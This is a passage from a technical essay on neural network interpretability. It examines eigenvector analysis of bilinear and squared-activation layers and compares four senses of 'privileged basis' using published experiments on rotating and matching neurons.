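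They also measured many directions at once in this model and in two larger ones, of 162 million and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 on inputs where the direction was active, and two gave more than 0.75 for most directions. These figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. In a separate test on the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The eigenvectors are exact for a given u, but an apparently small change in how we find u can greatly change how simple the result looks.

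Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) forms the same weighted sum of interaction matrices for a chosen task. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses polynomial functions to decompose representations and reads their geometry from the weights. It leaves the causal test of ablating these functions to future work.

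### Keeping the spectra with another activation

Bilinear layers perform slightly worse than SwiGLU layers. In tests by Pearce and colleagues, a SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6 per cent fewer passes through the data, although the difference almost vanished when both trained for the same time. Abohwo and Mosen designed their gate to remove this disadvantage while preserving the eigenvectors.

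When both kinds of layer were trained on the image tasks, the average cosine similarity between their eigenvectors was at least 0.95 for the most important ones and never fell below 0.5 for the rest. On clothing images, the new gate lowered the final test loss from 0.567 to 0.389 and raised accuracy from 84.6 to 86.2 per cent. On children's stories, the loss barely changed, from 1.907 to 1.902.

The eigenvector method is not exact for the new layer, even when the eigenvectors are similar, because the layer's outputs are no longer quadratic. Multiplying one of a unit's two sets of input weights by a constant and dividing the other by it preserves the unit's interaction matrix but changes its output, so two layers can have identical eigenvectors and compute different functions. For large inputs, the gate levels off near 2 or −2, and the unit's output grows in proportion to the input instead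 of its square. Abohwo and Mosen show that their eigenvectors look meaningful and resemble the bilinear ones, but a stronger test would measure how well the eigenvector formula predicts the new layer's outputs.

### What eigenvectors cost

The eigenvectors do not single out particular directions for f = x1^2 + x2^2, because both eigenvalues are 1 and any two perpendicular directions can serve as the eigenvectors. When the eigenvalues are nearly equal, the eigenvectors are sensitive to small errors, which is the same problem as in the method that uses two outputs.

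Eigenvectors also differ between outputs, even when the outputs share their neurons. Suppose two neurons compute x1 and x1 + x2, and each square is a separate output. The only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along (1, 0) for the first output and (1, 1) for the second. If we choose u to add the outputs, the leading eigenvector points along (1, 0.618), which matches neither neuron's direction. The two outputs together determine the neurons here, but analysing one output direction at a time can miss them.

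Abohwo and Mosen describe a layer with a quadratic activation as the special case where all outputs have the same eigenvectors. This is true if the neurons' input weights are perpendicular, but not in the example, where they are 45 degrees apart. The digit classifier has ten outputs with 512 eigenvectors each. This gives 5,120 directions, ten times the number of bilinear units, though most have small eigenvalues. The eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so an image that matches one may also activate others. Pearce and colleagues had to correct for this when they designed their misleading patterns.

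They also describe a method that does not require choosing u. It finds the output directions that account for most of the tensor, then takes eigenvectors for each. In the digit classifier, the most important direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, especially 5. The researchers did not find the results noticeably easier to interpret than those for single digits.

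There is a further cost, which applies even with one output. Eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so we need an inner product on the input space, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Take the function

f = 16 x1^2 + 18 x1 x2 + 16 x2^2.

Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 25 and 7, so an analyst would report neurons that compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, up to scale. Now record the first input in units half as large, so that its value doubles to y1 = 2 x1. The same function becomes

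f = 4 y1^2 + 9 y1 x2 + 16 x2^2,

whose eigenvectors point along (1, 3) and (3, −1), with eigenvalues 17.5 and 2.5. In terms of the original inputs, these compute 2 x1 + 3 x2 and 6 x1 − x2. Merely changing a unit of measurement has produced different neurons and doubled the ratio of the eigenvalues.

The digit classifier's eigenvectors are perpendicular in the 512-dimensional embedding, not in pixel space. We could multiply the embedding by any invertible matrix and undo this in the bilinear layer without changing any scores. If the matrix is a rotation, the eigenvectors rotate with the embedding and give the same pictures when we translate them back into pixels, but a matrix that stretches some directions more than others generally changes the pictures. The similarity between training runs suggests that training tends to produce comparable embeddings, though the function from pixels to scores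 does not require this. Computing the eigenvectors in pixel space would remove the dependence on the embedding, but it would treat all pixels as equally important and unrelated.

In some networks, there is a reason to prefer one inner product. For example, if a normalisation step divides the input vector by its length, that length is part of what the network computes. Without such a reason, a change of input coordinates x = R x' turns B into R^T B R, and by Sylvester's law we can choose R to make every nonzero eigenvalue 1 or −1, so only the signature remains. For the function above, the coordinates 5(x1 + x2)/√2 and √7 (x1 − x2)/√2 turn f into a plain sum of two squares, and every perpendicular pair of directions in these coordinates is equally good. A second output can restore the lost information, because R^T B_1 R and R^T B_2 R have the same eigenvalues relative to each other as B_1 and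 B_2, for any R.

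## What "privileged basis" could mean

Many other sets of neurons can compute the same function as a one-output squared layer, so whether the layer's own axes are privileged depends on what we accept as a reason to single them out. One possible reason is that the activation function acts along them, which seems to identify them without an inner product. Eigenvectors do depend on an inner product, which an analyst has to choose or find in the network. Researchers use "privileged basis", or similar terms, in at least four senses.

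### Four senses of the term

In the activation sense, a basis is privileged if the activation function treats its directions differently from others. Godfrey and colleagues express this through intertwiners, which determine the neuron axes for ReLU. Their argument does not recover the axes for GELU, but George Bird's definition in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) covers both. Bird calls an activation isotropic if rotating its input only rotates its output, so that f(Rz) = R f(z) for every orthogonal matrix R, and anisotropic otherwise. With two or more neurons, every elementwise activation is anisotropic unless it only multiplies by a constant. The square, for example, leaves (1, 0) unchanged but maps (1/√2, 1/√2), a rotation of (1, 0), to (1/2, 1/2), which has length about 0.71 instead of 1.

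The best argument for this sense is that we can tell whether a basis is privileged from the activation's formula, before training the network. The answer also holds for every readout, including a probe that someone adds later.

In the encouragement sense, a basis is privileged if the architecture encourages features to align with it. This sense comes from the 2021 study of transformers that introduced the phrase "privileged basis". *Toy Models of Superposition* contrasts this with superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have neurons, which pulls features away from the axes. A basis can therefore be privileged even in a layer where few neurons correspond to a feature. Interpretability researchers most want to explain why some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, like the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, while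 others do not, and this sense addresses that question.

In the identifiability sense, a basis is privileged if the layer's function determines its neurons up to trivial symmetries. Two analysts with different weights for the same function will then find the same neurons. Usevich and colleagues do not use the phrase "privileged basis", but they call identifiability critical for interpretability and for "stitching", which joins parts of separately trained networks.

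In the alignment sense, a basis is privileged if trained networks are observed to favour it. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from studies of the visual cortex, where "privileged axes" means that certain patterns of response in single neurons recur from person to person, even though other patterns would carry the same information with the same geometry. Interpretability researchers study trained networks, so they could reasonably say that if neurons prove to be good units, it matters little whether the activation, the optimiser or the data made them so.

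### Three layers compared

The four senses disagree about layers that differ only slightly. The table assumes that W has full row rank.

| Sense | Squares, one output, equal output weights | Squares, two outputs, no parallel output vectors | Squared ReLU, one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encouragement | Not from the architecture | Possible | Possible |
| Identifiability | No | Yes | Yes, for almost all weights |
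| Alignment | Untested | Untested | Open, with ReLU networks as the nearest evidence |

The activation sense gives the same answer for all three layers, so it cannot explain why we can rotate the one-output squared layer and not the other two. The encouragement sense is harder to apply. The 2021 study counted MLP activations among the places with a privileged basis, which would make all three answers "yes". But the loss of the one-output squared layer does not depend on its hidden basis, so the architecture cannot favour one set of neurons. In the other two layers, a rotation changes the function, so the loss can depend on the basis, though it need not favour one in which neurons match features.

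For instance, in the layer with neurons x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 and a readout with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the neurons are identifiable because the layer's function determines them. But if the features that matter to people are x1 and x2, the neurons are not aligned with those features. Each neuron mixes the two equally, and training cannot separate them without changing what the layer computes.

When a layer has one output, its neurons can align with the inputs in every run even though the layer is not identifiable. For example, different sets of squared neurons can compute 4 x1^2 + x2^2, but weight decay on both layers favours neurons that compute multiples of x1 and x2. The neurons will align with the inputs if training runs long enough for weight decay to have this effect.

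### Rotating trained ReLU networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested the activation sense in two ways. The first used the Myrtle CNN, a five-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They mixed the channels of one layer with a random matrix and retrained only the later layers. Each channel applies the same weights at every position in the image. The baseline accuracy was about 87 per cent, and over ten trials accuracy fell significantly less with random intertwiners than with random orthogonal matrices.

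Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) extended this in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, using a Myrtle CNN that had reached 92 per cent accuracy. They rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained the rest, then did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. Accuracy fell significantly, and fell further as they reached later layers. The drop was similar to that from never training the frozen layers. Brown also worked on the earlier study, so the two results are not fully independent, but they agree that later ReLU layers cannot make up for an arbitrary rotation.

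A random rotation of a wide layer replaces every neuron with a mixture of nearly all of them. These experiments therefore show that the neuron basis is much better than a typical basis, but not that it is better than one a few degrees away.

The other experiment by Godfrey and colleagues, which counted the units that match a human concept, did include small rotations. To find matches, they used network dissection, a method that compares where a unit is active in an image with where labelled concepts appear. They repeated the count at several points along the shortest path from the neuron basis to a random one. All three of their models classified ImageNet photographs:

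| Model | ReLU at the measured output? | Matching units as the rotation grows |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Fall |
| ResNet-50, modified | No | Stay about the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rise |

The contrast between the two versions of ResNet-50 is the most informative part, because they differ mainly in that one activation. But the contrast is weakened by the fact that the models without the ReLU had far fewer matching units in any basis, so their counts could not fall as much.

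The rise in ConvNeXt fits the theory less well. If no direction were special, the count should stay level. A rise means that the original axes matched concepts less often than random directions did, so they were still special in some way. Godfrey and colleagues found a similar rise at a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50. They acknowledge that their theory leaves out regularisation and any implicit bias of the training algorithm, either of which could explain the rise.

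### Moving the special directions

In an ordinary network, the activation acts along the neuron axes, so we cannot tell whether features follow the activation or the neurons. Bird separated the two in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* by building activations that act along other directions. If features follow the activation, the network's representations should move to align with those directions.

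The main example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, trained on handwritten digits. Its compressed layer had 24 neurons, and Bird applied a tanh-like function along 48 special directions that were not the neuron axes. To see where the activation vectors pointed, Bird took a cone with a half-angle of about 26 degrees and rotated it through a full circle in the plane of each pair of special directions. At each angle, Bird recorded the share of test images whose activation vectors lay inside the cone.

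After training, the share rose and fell as the cone passed the special directions, but it stayed very low in the untrained network. No activation function came directly before the measured layer, so the limits of tanh could not have produced the clusters by themselves. Bird also used momentum gradient descent, normally distributed starting weights and no regularisation to keep other influences from favouring a basis. In the networks tested, representations did not cluster around the neuron axes when the activation acted along other directions.

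The clustering was uneven across planes. In some the share varied by around 90 per cent of the dataset, and in many it barely changed. Bird suggests that the network may use only some of the special directions, perhaps because it has more neurons than it needs, but does not establish why.

Moving the directions shows where clusters form, but not whether they would form without any special directions. For that, *Emergence of Quantised Representations* compares the elementwise tanh with an isotropic version, which applies tanh to the length of the vector and keeps its direction:

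f(z) = tanh(|z|) z / |z|.

The elementwise and isotropic tanh both turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0). They differ away from the axes, where (1, 1) becomes (0.76, 0.76) with the elementwise function and (0.63, 0.63) with the isotropic one. Bird made every other part of the autoencoder isotropic, so that only the activation could introduce special directions. Representations tended to form separate clusters with the elementwise tanh and to stay continuous with the isotropic one. A family of functions based on leaky ReLU gave the same contrast. In preliminary results, the networks with clustered representations also reconstructed their inputs less accurately.

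Bird's experiments are the strongest causal evidence of these that an activation function can shape representations, because they change almost nothing else. Bird used small autoencoders and chose conditions that remove the competing influences in an ordinary network.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

The alignment sense also raises the question of whether networks trained from different starting weights end up with the same neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls this the "convergent basis hypothesis". It compared ResNet20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Their representations matched better in the original neuron bases than after one of them was randomly rotated, and the match weakened gradually as the rotation grew. Networks with different architectures or different training images also matched better than chance.

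Brown and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They paired the neurons of two networks as well as possible and measured the correlation between partners. This correlation hardly changed as they widened ResNet20 up to 32 times, and it stayed far from a perfect match. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. So only certain bases work, but many different bases work equally well. They conclude that a network can have a privileged basis without a convergent one.

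The two studies use different baselines, so a pair of networks can match better than a rotated copy of the same pair, as *Soft Matching Distance* found, and still match worse than a pair of untrained networks. Godfrey and colleagues got an intermediate result when they connected the early layers of one network to the late layers of another in 32 pairs of Myrtle CNNs. When the connection could only permute and rescale channels, the loss of accuracy stayed below about 10 per cent at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear connection and an added constant, the networks lost almost no accuracy. The channels of the two networks evidently correspond in part, but neither network is a relabelled copy of the other.

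Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the shared axes help performance. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalized similarity to a reference network's axes at one layer. At every layer, the networks rewarded for similarity classified more accurately than those penalized for it (p < 10^(−4)), and the gap widened with depth. But the similarity measure also depends on what the layer represents as a whole, so penalizing similarity may have removed useful information as well as changed the axes. A fairer comparison would reward one group of networks for similarity to the reference network and another group for similarity to a rotated copy of it.

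### What this tells us about quadratic layers

None of these experiments used squared neurons. Godfrey and colleagues' theorem covers the square, but they measured only networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU, or outputs with no activation. Bird used variants of tanh and leaky ReLU. The explanation in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* relies on a network needing a non-polynomial activation to approximate arbitrary functions.

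A more specific reason not to carry Bird's conclusion over is that, in a one-output layer with equal output weights, the readout removes all of the anisotropy that the elementwise square introduces.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that rotates the hidden neurons of a trained quadratic or bilinear network. The closest evidence compares eigenvectors across training runs. Eigenvectors do not depend on the hidden basis, so they can match whether or not the neurons do. *Weight-based Decomposition* compared bilinear digit classifiers from five random starts for each model size. With a 300-dimensional hidden space, the leading five or so eigenvectors for each digit matched those in other runs with cosine similarities of about 0.9. With 30 dimensions, the similarities were still 0.5 to 0.6. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* later found similar agreement.

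A rotation test on squared neurons would need a different design from the ReLU experiments. First, it has to rotate the weighted sums. Network dissection rotates the activations, but rotating the squares does not give another set of squared neurons. Second, it should not use an ordinary random rotation when the output weights differ. For example, suppose the output weights are 1 and 2, the weighted sums are independent and normally distributed, and we rotate them by 45 degrees. The best new readout gives both squares a weight of 3/2, so the output at the point (3, 1) is 15 instead of 11. An experimenter would measure a loss of accuracy, although an elliptical rotation would leave the layer's output unchanged.

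The effect of a rotation also depends on where the layer is. In the middle of a network of ordinary width, a rotation would normally do damage, just as it does with ReLU. But we already know that the right rotation does no damage in a hidden layer that feeds a single output, even before retraining. An experiment on such a layer would instead show where training leaves the neurons. One could train the layer many times with Adam, with and without weight decay, and measure how close the neurons come to the eigenvectors of B or to known features of the data.

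### When a coincidence changes the verdict

The main objection to the identifiability sense is that it makes privilege depend on exact coincidences among the weights. With the readout rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), the two neurons can be rotated freely, so their axes are not privileged. If one output weight changes from 2 to 2.0001, the output vectors are no longer parallel, and the axes become privileged. No analyst could notice the difference in the layer's behaviour, so it is strange for a useful concept to depend on such a small change.

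The objection fails for layers with one output. Their output vectors are single numbers and therefore parallel, so no change to the output weights can make the neurons identifiable as long as at least two of those weights are nonzero. Usevich and colleagues also apply the term "identifiable" to whole architectures, and adjusting a weight does not change whether an architecture is identifiable.

The activation sense also has such jumps, as will any yes-or-no test for an exact symmetry. Leaky ReLU with a negative slope of 0.999 has only permutations and positive scalings as intertwiners. At a slope of exactly 1, it becomes the identity, and every invertible matrix is an intertwiner.

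This still leaves particular weights in layers with several outputs, and there a better answer is to measure how much the function changes for each degree of rotation. Scale the neurons so that every output vector has length 1. Turning neurons i and j by a small angle t, in radians, lowers z_i^2 by about 2t z_i z_j and raises z_j^2 by the same amount. If u_i and u_j are their output vectors, the layer's output changes by about

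2t z_i z_j (u_j − u_i).

The size of 2 z_i z_j is at most z_i^2 + z_j^2, so the change per radian is at most |u_j − u_i| times that sum. If the angle between the output vectors is θ, then |u_j − u_i| = 2 sin(θ/2). When the vectors point in nearly opposite directions, we use a hyperbolic rotation instead. This replaces u_j − u_i with u_i + u_j, and θ is then the angle between u_i and −u_j.

| Angle between output vectors | Largest change per degree of rotation, as a share of z_i^2 + z_j^2 |
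|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0 |
| 0.1 degrees | 0.003 per cent |
| 1.8 degrees | 0.05 per cent |
| 18.4 degrees, as for (1, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.56 per cent |
| 90 degrees | 2.5 per cent |

In this table, a small change in the weights produces only a small change in how strongly the readout distinguishes the neurons. The earlier category "not identifiable" corresponds to zero, at one end of this scale. The scale also agrees with the earlier bound for nearly parallel output vectors.

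The scale has its own drawbacks. It depends on which hidden points the data reach, because a pair of neurons that are never active together has z_i z_j = 0 and can be rotated slightly with almost no effect. A yes-or-no answer also requires a threshold, which depends on the purpose. A change of 0.05 per cent per degree may be too small to affect a classifier's accuracy but large enough to change the course of a long training run.

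### Privileged relative to what?

The senses conflict mainly because each treats privilege as a property of the basis alone. Defining privilege relative to an activation, a readout and a training procedure would avoid this. Under this proposed definition, anyone who calls a basis privileged should say which of these single it out. The field does not currently follow this convention.

Relative to the activation alone, the neuron axes are privileged if permutations and scalings are the only linear maps before the activation that can be replaced by linear maps after it. Relative to the activation and the readout together, they are privileged to the degree that rotating the neurons changes the layer's function, even after the best adjustment of the output weights. When we add the training procedure, which includes the starting weights, optimiser, penalties and data, the question is whether training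 ends near some weight settings in a fibre more often than near others.

In a one-output layer with output weights fixed at 1, the axes are privileged relative to the square alone, but not once the readout is included. Gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights does not change that. If the output weights are also trained and weight decay applies to both layers, training favours the eigenvectors of B whenever B's nonzero eigenvalues differ. Adam is not equivariant under rotations, but which basis it favours in a squared layer is an open question.

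Dropout shows why the data have to be included. During training, it switches off each neuron at random with some probability δ and divides the remaining activations by 1 − δ. For a one-output squared layer, this adds

δ/(1 − δ) · (a_1^2 z_1^4 + ... + a_h^2 z_h^4)

to the expected squared error on each input. Suppose that both output weights are 1 and that the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum in brackets is 1 for neurons that compute x1 and x2, but 1/2 after a 45-degree turn, so dropout favours neurons that mix the two inputs. If the inputs are instead independent standard normal numbers, the sum averages 6 at every angle and dropout has no preference.

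A forum post about a small ReLU model, *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output*, reports something similar. Low dropout rates pushed the model away from the neuron axes, and the effect weakened or disappeared when most features were present at once. At dropout rates above 50 per cent, however, the model seemed to align with the axes. The calculation for squared neurons does not predict this reversal, because changing δ only multiplies the preference by a positive number.

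Under this proposal, the residual stream can, without contradiction, lack a privileged basis relative to the layers that read and write it and still have one relative to Adam. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam caused the extreme values along the stream's coordinates.

*Weight-based Decomposition* argues that elementwise nonlinearities make neurons a privileged basis, which prevents researchers from working with combinations of neurons, and it recommends bilinear layers instead. But a bilinear layer also multiplies its two factors coordinate by coordinate. If we mix the coordinates of each factor separately, only permutations and scalings pass through the product, so bilinear units also have a privileged basis relative to the activation. Their advantage is that, after the readout, an analyst can study any output direction through a single symmetric matrix. Mentioning the readout would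 make the argument more accurate without weakening its case for bilinear layers.

The relational definition is arguably too broad, since almost any basis is privileged relative to something. For example, a researcher could attach a probe that distinguishes any chosen set of neurons. The definition therefore has to be limited to activations, readouts and procedures that belong to the network or its training. Even then, whether features lie along a privileged basis has to be measured separately, because a network's activation, readout and training might all single out the same axes while every neuron responds to a mix of unrelated things.
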